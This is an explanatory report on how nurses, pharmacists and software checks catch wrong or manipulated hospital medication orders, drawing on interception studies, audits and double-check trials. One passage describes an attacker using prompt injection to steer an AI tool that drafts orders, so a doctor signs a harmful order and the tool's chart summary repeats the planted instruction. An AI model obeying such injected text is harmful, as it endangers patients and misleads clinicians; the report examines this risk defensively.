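# Final human checks as a defense against manipulated clinical orders

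## What gets checked between a clinical order and the patient?

A final human check is the last time a person verifies a treatment before it reaches the patient. In a hospital, a bedside nurse usually checks the drug, the patient and the instruction on the screen, then gives or withholds the dose. The instruction comes from a clinical order, an entry in the patient's record to give a drug, fluid, test or treatment. Some orders are wrong, and hospitals rely on pharmacists and nurses to stop the harmful ones.

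A manipulated order is one that somebody has deliberately made harmful by forging or altering it, falsifying the data behind it, or steering the AI system that drafted it. Nearly all research on final checks concerns honest mistakes and reports two rates. The interception rate is the share of known errors that staff kept from reaching the patient. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that study participants found. Neither rate applies directly to manipulated orders, because mistakes often look odd, while a person who tampers with an order can try to make it look routine.

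Software now does much of the checking. Prescribers write orders and receive warnings through computerized order entry, and by 2025, 90% of hospitals met the standard for it set by Leapfrog Group (2026), a nonprofit that grades US hospitals on safety. Medical Economics (2026) put the share meeting the standard for bedside barcode scanning at 93%.

### From order entry to the bedside

A doctor might enter an ordinary computer order for heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting, to run into an adult's vein at 1,000 units an hour. US hospitals follow inspection guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the country's large public insurance programs. *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015) requires an order to include the patient's name, the drug, the dose, frequency and route, the date and time, the prescriber's name, and the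 patient's age and weight where the dose depends on them.

The software makes the first check by comparing the new order with stored dose limits and the patient's record, including allergies, other drugs and kidney function. If something conflicts, a warning appears. A hard stop blocks the action, while a soft stop is a warning the user can dismiss. Continuing despite a warning is called an alert override. The warning goes to whoever is at the keyboard, which matters when that person is not the doctor.

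A pharmacist reviews the order next. CMS expects this review for every drug order before the pharmacy dispenses the first dose, except in emergencies. According to Shermock, Shermock and Schepel (2023), in *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, the pharmacist checks the new drug's dose, route, frequency and duration against the patient's kidney function, age, sex, weight, allergies and other drugs. CMS adds duplicate treatments, conflicts with the patient's diseases or laboratory tests, and whether the treatment is appropriate at all. The pharmacist raises any doubts with the prescriber and documents the outcome. This is the broadest check an order gets, but the pharmacist works mostly from the record, often without seeing the patient.

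Not every order gets this review in time. When Shermock and colleagues described Helsinki University Hospital, pharmacists there verified only certain orders in some units, after the fact, and nurses could give drugs before anyone had reviewed the order. *The impact of pharmacists’ interventions within the Closed Loop Medication Management process* describes a similar gap at a university hospital in Hamburg. Pharmacists there check most ward prescriptions, but adult intensive care uses a separate program with only rudimentary dose checks, and pharmacists do not validate new prescriptions in that unit daily.

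The heparin then has to get to the ward. Most hospitals distribute drugs mainly through automated dispensing cabinets, according to *Guidelines for the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Cabinets* from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit. Many cabinets connect to the patient's record and check only whether a verified order for the drug exists before releasing it. Nurses can bypass this check for urgent drugs, and ISMP wants hospitals to monitor how often they do.

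On the ward, the order appears in the electronic medication administration record, which lists what the nurse should give and when, and records what the nurse gave. It takes its entries from the orders without adding a check, so a false order becomes a task on the nurse's list.

In barcode medication administration, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the drug at the bedside, and software compares both with the order. When the wristband is unreadable or the drug has no usable label, staff may use a workaround, an unofficial way of finishing a task that skips or imitates a required step.

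Heparin given by infusion also passes through a pump. Most US hospitals use "smart" pumps, which hold a library of minimum and maximum doses and rates for each drug, with soft and hard limits like those in order entry. Shermock and colleagues write that in some hospitals the pump takes its settings straight from the order once the nurse has scanned it. Elsewhere, the nurse types them in. Either way, the pump checks the settings against the library's range for the drug, but not against the patient's diagnosis.

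The nurse, sometimes with a colleague, makes the last check. Anticoagulants such as heparin are high-alert drugs, which El-Mouwfi and Wick (2025) define as drugs with a heightened risk of significant harm when used in error. For these drugs, a hospital may require an independent double check, in which two people verify separately and neither knows the other's result. If the first nurse says "ten milliliters an hour, right?" before the second has looked, it becomes a primed double check because the first has told the second what to expect.

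### The five rights

Nursing schools teach the bedside check as the "five rights": right patient, right drug, right dose, right route, and right time. Despite the name, the check mostly tests whether the treatment matches the order, not whether the treatment itself is right.

Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) explains that scanning the wristband confirms the right patient and scanning the drug verifies the other four rights. Here "right" can only mean "as ordered", because the software has only the order to compare the barcodes with. Checking whether the drug, dose and patient match the order is a conformity check, which assumes that the order is correct.

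In a plausibility check, a person judges whether the order itself makes sense for this patient, which a barcode scan can't determine. The person checking has to know roughly what the drug's usual dose is, what the drug does, why this patient is getting it, and what about the patient (low weight, failing kidneys, recent surgery) would make a usual dose dangerous.

The official wording of the five rights includes both conformity and plausibility checks. In the CMS guidance, "right patient" means that the patient's identity agrees with the administration record and the label, and "right time" means keeping to the prescribed schedule. Both are purely conformity checks. "Right medication" means that the drug matches the prescription and that the patient has no documented allergy to it, so the nurse also consults a second part of the record. "Right route" means that the method suits the drug and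 the patient, which goes beyond matching. "Right dose" means that the dose matches the prescription and that the prescribed dose is not unsafely high or low. A nurse who follows the guidance to the letter must therefore check whether the prescribed dose is plausible, which scanning does not do.

CMS warns in its guidance that errors can get through even when staff follow all five rights strictly, for example when the prescription was wrong to begin with. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) makes many changes but leaves the five rights as they were. Some authors would extend the list to nine, and one of the additions, an appropriate reason for the drug, would directly add a check on whether the order is plausible. CMS mentions the longer list but does not require it, noting that there is no consensus. A longer list may not help much. IHI, a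 healthcare-improvement institute, quotes Judy Smetzer of ISMP, who called the five rights "merely broadly stated goals" with no guidance on how to reach them and thought that adding more rights was not the answer.

Managers can also track scans more easily than they can track whether staff question orders. Hospitals can count scans by ward and even by nurse, and Leapfrog Group asks for scans of both patient and drug in 95% of bedside administrations. CMS encourages a culture in which staff question orders, but no report shows whether a nurse considered if a dose was right before giving it.

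An accidental overdose in San Francisco shows what can happen when the two checks disagree. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) describes a nurse, Brooke Levitt, whose screen called for 39 antibiotic pills for a 16-year-old boy. That seemed like a lot to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. When she scanned the first pill, the system showed 39 as the intended dose. She wondered whether the boy might be in a research program, and gave him the pills. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived. Levitt's doubt was a correct plausibility check. The scan confirmed only that 39 was the number in the order, but she took it as confirmation that the dose was right. Robert Wachter, the physician who interviewed her, said people defer to technology because they are "so used to it being righter than we are". Researchers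 call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output and look less hard for contrary evidence.

### Heparin at ten times the dose

Suppose somebody changes the heparin order from 1,000 to 10,000 units an hour. The patient, drug, route and schedule stay the same. The pharmacy supplies heparin in 250-milliliter bags of 25,000 units.

Order entry could stop a tenfold heparin rate, which should exceed any sensible dose limit, if the hospital has set one. But the warning appears to the person making the change. Someone using a doctor's login to do harm will dismiss a soft stop, so only a hard stop protects the patient. If someone changes the stored order later, outside the normal entry screen, there may be no warning at all.

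The pharmacist probably has the best chance of catching the change, because 10,000 units an hour is far outside normal treatment and the review is meant to flag such doses. But if the order is changed after the pharmacist verifies it, the pharmacist will have seen only the original dose.

The order then passes several checks because everything matches. The cabinet releases the heparin because a verified order for it exists. The administration record displays 10,000 units an hour because that is now the order. The wristband belongs to the right patient, and the bag is the same one the nurse would have hung for the correct dose. Its barcode identifies the drug and the strength, which are both correct, and the overdose comes entirely from how fast the pump runs. A tenfold dose of tablets at least means ten times as many tablets, and that many pills can raise doubts, as the 39 did for Levitt,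 but an infusion bag looks the same at either dose.

An infusion pump will block a manipulated order for heparin at 10,000 units an hour if its drug library has a hard limit below that rate and the nurse is using the library. A soft limit only requires the nurse to confirm the dose, which the nurse may do because it matches the order. If the pump takes its settings from the order, the two will match even when the order is wrong, so a match is not evidence that the dose is right.

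Every right the nurse checks passes because the infusion matches the order, so catching the error depends on the nurse's knowledge. The pump would run at 100 milliliters an hour instead of 10, and the bag would be empty in two and a half hours instead of lasting about a day. A nurse who has hung a lot of heparin would likely find that strange, but someone new to the ward, or covering for a colleague with six other patients, might not. If the infusion was already running at the old rate, the jump is another clue.

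A second nurse helps only if they do more than compare the pump with the order, because the two match. They would have to recalculate the dose from the patient's weight and the hospital's heparin protocol, or at least ask what the usual heparin rate is. Blood tests would show that the patient's blood was clotting far too slowly, but only after the patient had received the drug.

### Three ways to manipulate an order, and what the nurse has left

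In the heparin example, the order was false and the rest of the record was true. This kind of manipulation, a forged or altered order, leaves the nurse the most evidence to work with. The diagnosis, weight, previous day's doses, doctor's notes and team handover all still describe the real patient, and a forged order may contradict several of them. A nurse who compares the order with these sources can find the conflict, but none of the conformity checks includes that comparison.

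When data are falsified, the doctor is genuine and the order follows sensibly from the record, but somebody has changed the record. Heparin dosing depends on weight and on clotting tests, and if either is wrong, a careful doctor can write a harmful order in good faith. The pharmacist then checks the order against the same false numbers. Some US hospitals build calculators into the administration record that tell the nurse how to adjust a heparin infusion after each test, but a calculator will use a false result just as it would a true one. The plausibility check is weaker too, because it relies partly on knowledge of the patient that comes from the falsified record. A dose that would be absurd for any adult still looks absurd. For anything less extreme, the nurse can check the patient directly by weighing them again, repeating the blood test, asking about allergies, or noticing bruises that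 do not fit the clotting result on the screen.

The remaining route is through an AI tool that reads the record and drafts orders for a doctor to sign. An attacker may be able to steer such a tool by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the material it reads. Under the CMS guidance, a nurse gives drugs only on the order of an authorized practitioner, so a doctor still has to sign the draft. Once signed, the order is authentic by any test a computer can apply, because it comes from a real prescriber with a real login. The underlying data may still be intact, and the nurse can compare the order with original test results and with notes that colleagues wrote themselves. The summary at the top of the chart and the stated reason for the order are poor checks if the same tool wrote them, because they may contain the same false instruction in more persuasive form.

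A nurse who doubts an order will usually phone the prescriber, but how well that call works as a check depends on the kind of manipulation. If someone forged the order, the doctor will immediately say they never wrote it. If the data are false, the doctor will probably open the record, find the same numbers and confirm the dose. If the doctor signed a draft written by an AI, they may well confirm it from memory. The nurse has to get that doctor to work through the dose again, which is harder than asking a busy colleague whether the order is theirs.

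## How many wrong orders do nurses and pharmacists catch?

Nurses and pharmacists stop many wrong orders. The share is hard to measure because researchers also have to find the orders that got past them. A team in Boston made a thorough attempt in 1993 at two hospitals that still ran largely on paper.

### Two Boston hospitals in 1993

Over six months, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, followed adult patients on 11 medical, surgical and intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least daily, asked staff about drug problems and read every patient's chart. When they found a possible error, someone from the same profession as the people involved interviewed them and promised confidentiality. The team counted only events in which an error had injured a patient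 or could have. It traced 264 such events to 334 errors, because one event could involve mistakes at several stages.

| Stage of the error | Errors | Stopped before reaching the patient | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's order | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Copying and verifying the order | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispensing | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse giving the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |
| All stages | 334 | 91 | 27% |

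Of the 63 ordering errors that staff stopped, nurses caught 55 and pharmacists 8. Another 41 errors injured the patient, and the remaining 26 got through but happened to do no harm. Staff stopped 35 of the 50 wrong doses but only 28 of the 80 other ordering errors, probably because a nurse can compare a dose with the usual one, while a badly chosen drug may look odd only to someone who knows the patient's condition. The tenfold heparin order is the kind of error that Boston staff caught most often. A manipulated order for an ordinary dose of an unsuitable drug would be closer to the other errors, of which they caught about a third.

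Pharmacists stopped 8 of the 130 bad orders. Nurses stopped 55 of the remaining 122, or 45%. This assumes that pharmacists caught all 8 before a nurse saw them. If nurses had seen all 130, their share would be 42%, so the assumption makes little difference.

How the hospitals worked in 1993 matters more. Doctors wrote most of the faulty orders by hand and entered only about 12% by computer. Unit secretaries copied orders onto medication sheets, and nurses checked the copies and took down telephone orders themselves. A nurse could therefore catch a bad order at the desk, well before the dose was due, and the 55 catches include those as well as any at the bedside. Electronic orders eliminate both the copying and that early check. Software can also flag some of the most obvious errors, such as a Boston order for 1 gram of the sedative lorazepam instead of 1 milligram. The bad orders that reach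 a nurse today are probably harder to recognize, so 45% may well be too high an estimate for the final human check alone.

Doctors ordered drugs for 15 patients whose allergies to those drugs were documented elsewhere in their records. Nurses stopped 10 of those orders and gave the drug in the other 5 cases. At one of the hospitals, as many as six people might record an allergy, each in a different place. Some order sheets listed the allergy at the top and an order for the same drug directly below it.

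### Why one paper has 2% and the other 0%

A low rate is expected at administration, because there is usually nobody left to catch a mistake once a nurse has started giving a drug. But the 126 administration errors also include orders that were wrong from the start. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, Leape and colleagues recorded an error at ordering, another at dispensing and another at administration, because the pharmacist and the nurse had each had a chance to stop it. If the nurse did stop it, they recorded no administration error. The 2% is therefore based on many of the cases where nurses missed other people's mistakes, but not on the cases where they caught them.

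Bates, Cullen and colleagues (1995) studied the same patients in the companion paper, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events*, but reported an interception rate of 0% at administration, probably because they counted events rather than errors. AHRQ, a US government health research agency, summarized both papers in *System and equipment changes could reduce hospital medication errors*, which gives 83 intercepted events, compared with 91 intercepted errors in the other paper. If Bates and colleagues assigned each event to a single stage, they could have counted the two intercepted administration errors under an earlier stage.

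The totals by stage fit this explanation. The medical news site MDedge gives Bates's split as 49% at ordering and 26% at administration. Applied to the 264 events, that makes about 129 ordering events, almost the same as the 130 ordering errors, but only about 69 administration events, compared with 126 errors. The nearly 60 other administration errors were presumably cases where something had already gone wrong and the nurse did not stop it. If so, the 0% covers only mistakes that began with the nurse, and the 45% is the better guide to how well nurses catch a bad order.

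### The errors nobody noticed

Interception rates tend to overstate the share of wrong orders that staff catch. Researchers usually hear about an order that a nurse stops, but they may never count one that everyone misses if the patient shows no obvious harm. Suppose doctors write 200 harmful orders, staff stop 60, and investigators find 70 of the 140 that got through. The investigators will report that staff stopped 60 of 130, or 46%, when the true figure is 30%.

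National estimates have the same gap. *Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* (2018) puts the total at 237 million errors a year, most with little or no potential for harm. Staff probably catch many of these before they reach the patient, according to the report, but nobody knows how many.

The Boston team read charts daily and found some errors that staff had missed, but Leape and colleagues accepted that others had escaped them. They also noted that a catch leaves no record if a nurse questions a wrong dose over the telephone and the doctor corrects it before she writes it down. They thought the real interception rate might therefore be considerably higher.

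Missed errors are the bigger worry with manipulated orders, because an order or test result that fooled the nurse may also fool a chart reviewer.

Research teams in Australia searched patient records for errors, whether or not anyone had noticed them at the time. ISQua's *What are incident reports telling us?* describes an audit of two hospitals in which reviewers found 539 prescribing errors likely to lead to harm. According to the records, staff had noticed 118 of them (21.9%). Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, audited 7,785 patient records at two children's hospitals between 2016 and 2020. Staff had noticed 26.1% of 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors.

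Electronic orders seem to have helped staff catch slightly more errors. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, followed a children's hospital as its wards moved from paper to software. Three pharmacists from outside the hospital reviewed 35,260 orders. Staff noticed 9.3% of the prescribing errors on paper, 15.4% in the first 70 days with the software, and 17.3% a year later. These figures are lower than those in the other audits partly because they include trivial errors, which staff have less reason to pursue. Some of the rise may come from better records, because the reviewers could count a catch only if someone had documented it.

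"Noticed" is also a looser standard than "intercepted", because it would include a note correcting the order after the patient has had several doses. Li and colleagues found that staff had noticed only 7 of 40 errors that harmed patients, but that number was almost bound to be low, because an order that a nurse stops in time can't harm anyone and so wouldn't be among the 40.

Staff caught 22% to 26% of potentially serious errors in the audits and 48% in the Boston study. The Boston investigators could ask staff about catches that weren't recorded in the chart, while the Australian reviewers were better placed to find errors that everyone had missed. The true interception rate for serious accidental errors is probably between a quarter and a half, but the hospitals, patients and definitions differ too much to narrow it further.

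A hospital can't use incident reports to work out what share of wrong orders its own staff catch. Li and colleagues found reports for only 36 of 11,302 prescribing errors. Observers also saw nurses make 2,883 errors while giving drugs, none of which were reported. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* (Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman, 2020) used 775 incident reports from Sweden and found that administration errors reached patients more often than prescribing errors did. That agrees with the Boston finding, but it covers only reported errors.

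Electronic systems can also introduce errors, such as a wrong choice from a drop-down menu. In interviews for *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, staff in an Australian health district said that pharmacists and nurses were the main people who found these errors. Some added that nurses often struggled to find them because they had to infer the doctor's intention from what the system showed. A nurse looking at a forged order has the same difficulty, and there may be no doctor's intention behind it.

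### What pharmacists stop, and what gets past them

In Boston, pharmacists made only 12% of all interceptions. They sometimes lacked the test results and clinical details needed to recognize a bad order. Pharmacists with electronic records can see much more, and they now stop many errors. Cabri, Barsegyan and colleagues (2021) counted 7,187 errors that pharmacists caught while reviewing new orders at 11 US hospitals over six weeks in early 2019, including only cases in which the doctor accepted the pharmacist's advice. Reviewers judged that 3,349 of the errors could have had serious consequences and that another 175 could have threatened the patient's life. One pharmacist stopped an order for 984 units of long-acting insulin. Someone had meant to lower the dose from 18 units to 16 but had entered 16 units per kilogram.

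An order that extreme would probably stand out whether it was an accident or an attack. But the 7,187 catches don't include the errors pharmacists missed, and Cabri and colleagues say the number of those still needs study. The hospitals' rates ran from 4 to 87 catches per 1,000 patient days. A high rate could mean that pharmacists were more careful, that doctors made more errors, or, since recording was voluntary, that pharmacists were more willing to fill in the form. An audit of 68 New Zealand pharmacies also counted only the problems pharmacists found, which numbered 1,247 according to RNZ's *Pharmacists pick up 1257 mistakes in prescriptions in a week* (2025).

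A comparison from China suggests how much an ordinary check can miss. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* describes a center that prepares intravenous drugs, where pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. They found 94 improper prescriptions among 39,798 in the control group, and 400 among 39,810 in a group under a new way of working. If the two groups contained about the same number of bad prescriptions, the usual check missed at least three-quarters of them, and the 0.24% it found was well below the true error rate.

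Finding an error doesn't always stop it, either. *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist* cites earlier studies of hospitals with electronic orders and built-in warnings, where prescribers resolved 71% to 81% of the errors that pharmacists raised. Where a pharmacist also worked on the ward, they resolved up to 90%. In Boston, nurses and pharmacists sometimes could not tell which doctor had written a doubtful order. Many did not know what to do if the doctor dismissed their concern, or thought the official procedure was useless.

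### Which nurses look for errors

Hospitals might expect to catch more errors by adding nurses, but there is little sign of that in a survey of 686 nurses on 82 general wards in New Jersey. Flynn, Liang and colleagues (2012), in *Nurses’ Practice Environments, Error Interception Practices, and Inpatient Medication Errors*, asked how often nurses did four things:

- compare the medication administration record with the patient's record at the start of a shift
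- work out the reason for each drug
- ask doctors to rewrite orders that used improper abbreviations
- make sure that patients and families knew enough about the drugs to question a change

Wards where nurses reported doing these checks more often had fewer reported errors that reached patients. Each extra point on the 4-to-20 scale was associated with 0.19 fewer errors per 1,000 patient days. The average was 1.42. Nurses also did more of this checking on wards where they got on well with doctors and where the hospital invested in training and quality of care. Nursing hours per patient were not associated with either the checking or the errors.

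Both measures are unreliable because the nurses rated their own habits and the error counts came from incident reports. A ward with few reported errors may be safe, or its staff may miss many errors. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence that staffing makes no difference.

These habits help against manipulated orders because most of them go beyond a conformity check. A patient who knows the usual dose may object to a new one, even if the change looks normal on the screen. Comparing records at the start of a shift helps less if somebody changes the order later.

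### Undercover tests at pharmacies

Testers can measure what share of wrong orders gets caught by planting the errors themselves. They know how many dangerous prescriptions they handed over, so they can count the ones nobody questioned as misses.

The Chicago Tribune tested retail pharmacies with prescriptions for pairs of drugs that interact dangerously. Columbia Journalism Review's *How The Chicago Tribune used ‘rock-solid science’ to shake up pharmacies* (2017) describes the method. A Chicago physician wrote the prescriptions, and 15 reporters took them to 255 pharmacies in Illinois and three neighboring states. The reporters gave their real names and answered questions truthfully, but did not say they were journalists. One pair was the antibiotic clarithromycin and the cholesterol drug simvastatin, according to Fox News' *Newspaper investigation reveals dangerous pharmacy oversight may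 be putting patients at risk*.

The Chicago Tribune's *Pharmacies miss half of dangerous drug combinations* (2016) reported that 52% of the pharmacies tested sold both drugs without mentioning the interaction. Among the chains, CVS had the highest failure rate, at 63%, and Walgreens had the lowest, at 30%. MedCity News' *How is this still a thing?* reported that independent pharmacies neither warned the customer nor called the prescriber 72% of the time.

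U.S. News & World Report ran a similar test in 1996. According to a summary in the archive of IRE, an association of investigative journalists, the magazine tested 245 pharmacies in seven cities, and well over half of the pharmacists were willing to fill prescriptions for drug combinations that were risky or even potentially fatal.

These tests come closer to a manipulated order than anything in the Boston or Australian data, because someone chose the dangerous combination on purpose and a real doctor signed the prescriptions. A pharmacist who checked only whether the prescriptions were genuine would have found nothing wrong. Unlike the reporters, a real attacker might try to hide the danger.

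The failure rates don't apply directly to hospitals. A hospital pharmacist can usually see the patient's diagnosis and test results, and can reach the prescriber more easily than a pharmacist in a busy shop can. The tests also don't show whether the pharmacists who failed overlooked the interaction or noticed it and decided to say nothing, and they don't cover nurses. Newspapers can't test nurses by sending reporters to hospital beds with harmful orders, so the comparable evidence for nurses comes from simulations in which researchers plant the errors.

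## How well do nurses find planted errors, and does a second nurse help?

In a randomized trial published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in March 2026, researchers planted errors in simulated nursing work to compare single checks with independent double checks. Nurses caught 66.3% of the planted errors with single checks and 77.7% with double checks, so two nurses still missed more than a fifth.

### What the second nurse adds

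The researchers recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour sessions with two nurses in each. In each session, one nurse checked some sets of drugs alone, and both nurses went through the five rights separately for the others. The researchers randomized the order of the two methods and the drugs used with each. In all, the nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to find an error.

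| Nurses | Errors found, single check | Errors found, independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Only experienced nurses found more errors with a double check. Early-career nurses found slightly fewer, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Across all nurses, double checking improved error detection by an estimated 11% after statistical adjustment, with a plausible range of 1% to 21%. That is less than a truly separate second check should add. Double checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

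In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article about the trial and her team's earlier work, Westbrook (2026) reports that the newer nurses did significantly better than the experienced ones when checking alone. The reason isn't clear, but newer nurses may still go through every step they were taught, while experienced nurses may have learned which steps rarely reveal errors.

The trial also looked for social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. The researchers compared how many errors nurses found when checking alone and when checking first in a pair. The first checker does the same job as a lone checker but knows a colleague will look again. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors alone than as first checkers. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs, which seems to refer to each nurse's own performance, since the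 two nurses together found more.

Social loafing also occurs outside hospitals. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two aviation studies in which two-person teams noticed no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In experiments with a chemical plant task, people checked the automation's decisions less often when they had a partner. In one experiment, the drop was so large that the two partners together checked about as many decisions as one person did alone.

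Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021) worked on double checks at a children's hospital in Michigan. In *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety*, they argue that a second nurse's "good catch" may be an error the first nurse would not have made when working alone. They also suggest that a nurse may work faster and less thoroughly with a drug that the pharmacy has prepared, the scanner has accepted or a colleague has checked. If so, nurses would also be less thorough with a manipulated order that had passed those earlier checks.

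### Mismatches and wrong orders

The trial's main figures combine all the planted errors, so they don't show how often nurses questioned an order that was itself wrong. Nurses can catch a wrong vial with a conformity check, but they need a plausibility check to catch a wrong order, whether or not it was manipulated. Three smaller simulations provide more evidence on how well nurses perform each check.

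In the first study, Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking (summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, 2018). The pairs treated a simulated adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers planted a wrong vial and an order with the wrong dose for the patient's weight.

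White and colleagues (2010) tested ten chemotherapy nurses in a Toronto laboratory. Each nurse acted as the second checker for 14 infusion pumps that an actor had programmed, while other actors played patients and interrupted with conversation. The nurses used their unit's existing checklist for half the pumps and a redesigned one for the rest.

Alsulami (2013), in *Medication errors in children*, gave nurses at an English children's hospital paper charts for dummy patients. Each nurse worked once alone and once with a colleague, on different days and with different patients. The charts contained eight planted faults, none of them a mismatch between drug and order. Anyone who read the charts carefully could see four: two painkiller doses that the child had already received, a missing blood test result and a blank allergy section. Finding the other four took some knowledge of the drugs. One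 antibiotic was risky for a child with a penicillin allergy, another was ordered intravenously but at a rectal dose, and two were due four times a day instead of twice.

| Simulation | Planted error | Found by single check | Found by double check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglass | Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Douglass | Order with the wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |
| White | Wrong pump settings | Not tested | 80–90% |
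| White | Drug label differs from order | Not tested | 45–60% |
| White | Wrong patient | Not tested | 15–80% |
| White | Order clinically wrong for the patient | Not tested | 0% |
| Alsulami | Faults in the order or record | 64% | 88% |

The ranges for White's study show the results with the two checklists. Nurses found 15% of the wrong-patient errors with the old checklist, which had a general instruction to check the patient's identity, and 80% with the new one, which told them exactly what to compare on the wristband and the label. The new checklist also included a plausibility check, which asked nurses to stop and think, "Knowing all you know, does this order make sense to you?" Nurses using it still missed every order that was clinically wrong.

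In the sepsis simulation, all the double-checking pairs found the wrong vial, but two-thirds of them missed the wrong dose. Sometimes the first nurse had doubts, but the second nurse gave false reassurance or hurried the first along. Only 2 single-checking pairs and 7 double-checking pairs found the dose error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Alsulami's nurses did far better than White's with faults in the order or record. The most likely explanation is that several of these faults were on the chart the nurse was holding, while White's nurses had to compare an order with chemotherapy protocols from memory. But the totals combine all eight faults, so they don't show whether nurses found the wrong doses as often as the blank allergy section.

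*Opioid Room of Horrors*, a more recent simulation with nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors, fits this explanation. Participants noticed a documented allergy about as often (55%) as a wristband that didn't match the record (60%). An order that conflicts with a recorded allergy is wrong in itself, but the evidence against it is written down. A forger could avoid such conflicts by choosing a drug to which the patient has no recorded allergy and a dose that is harmful only because of, say, the patient's weight. The sepsis and chemotherapy simulations suggest that nurses would miss most such orders, even when working in pairs.

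### Why nurses may do better in a simulation

Nurses in a simulation know someone is watching them, and they soon learn there are errors to find. In the 2026 trial there was more than one chance to find an error for every two doses. A nurse who keeps finding errors has good reason to keep looking, but seriously harmful orders are much rarer on a ward. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* notes that people who rarely find a mistake come to question whether double checks are useful, and that checking often becomes a habit done with little thought.

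Wards are also busier than laboratories. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses skip or shorten double checks. White's actors interrupted the nurses too, but a laboratory session doesn't reproduce a whole shift in which several patients need something at once.

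Even under observation, people often skip most of a double check. Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors* completed a median of one of the seven steps. The most common step was checking the dose, which fewer than half did.

On a real ward, a nurse who looked after the same patient yesterday may remember the previous dose, and the patient or a parent can object to a new one. Simulations with dummies lack these checks, so they may underestimate how well nurses notice a sudden change in a familiar treatment. For most other errors, the simulated detection rates are probably too high.

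### What happens on real wards

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook's team observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital in 2016. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses carried one out for 36 (1.0%). They did a primed double check for 92.5%, and the check was incomplete or missing for the remaining 6.5%.

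The double checks, nearly all of them primed, had no measurable benefit. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the result was compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. A modest benefit is still possible.

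The study also provides little evidence about wrong orders, because the researchers judged each dose mainly against what the doctor had ordered. A nurse who carried out a forged order exactly as written, following the usual procedures, would have made no error by this measure. Primed checks did not measurably improve conformity to orders, which ought to be easier than detecting wrong ones.

Double checks looked more useful when policy made them optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses in this group. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the other optional doses. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. But they were also more likely to double-check when they weren't multitasking, so some of the difference may come from calmer conditions. The researchers adjusted for this, but they did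 not randomly assign the checks.

The Sydney hospital had a detailed procedure, with a flow chart, under which nurses were not to share information before or during the check, so a vague policy doesn't explain the shortage of independent checks there. In a 2016 study cited by ISMP, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. When Alsulami surveyed 48 nurses, 40 said they knew exactly what their hospital's double check involved, but only one gave a complete definition. Nurses in the 2026 trial, who had just done independent checks, overwhelmingly told the researchers that such checks were impractical on busy wards.

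In other ward research, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduced errors or harm. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies looked at harm to patients.

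In a response, NursingCenter (2019) pointed out that six of the studies hadn't tested the link between double-checking and errors, and that two studies of checks described as independent had found fewer errors. An older trial, which *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* calls a classic, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The researchers who ran it doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

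### Removing the requirement

When a nurse in the Michigan hospital's children's intensive care unit scanned one of the listed drugs, the computer locked until a second nurse signed off, so nurses could not skip the required double check. Finding a second nurse took 7.5 minutes on average and once took 32. Konwinski and colleagues report that the rate of errors with those drugs fell from 1.21% to 0.78% in the first year after the hospital dropped the requirement.

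A longer analysis of 37,968 doses given to 4,417 children over 40 months did not confirm the apparent improvement. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) reports that double checks made no difference to recorded errors, length of stay or deaths. A double check took 9.7 minutes, compared with 1.94 minutes for a single check.

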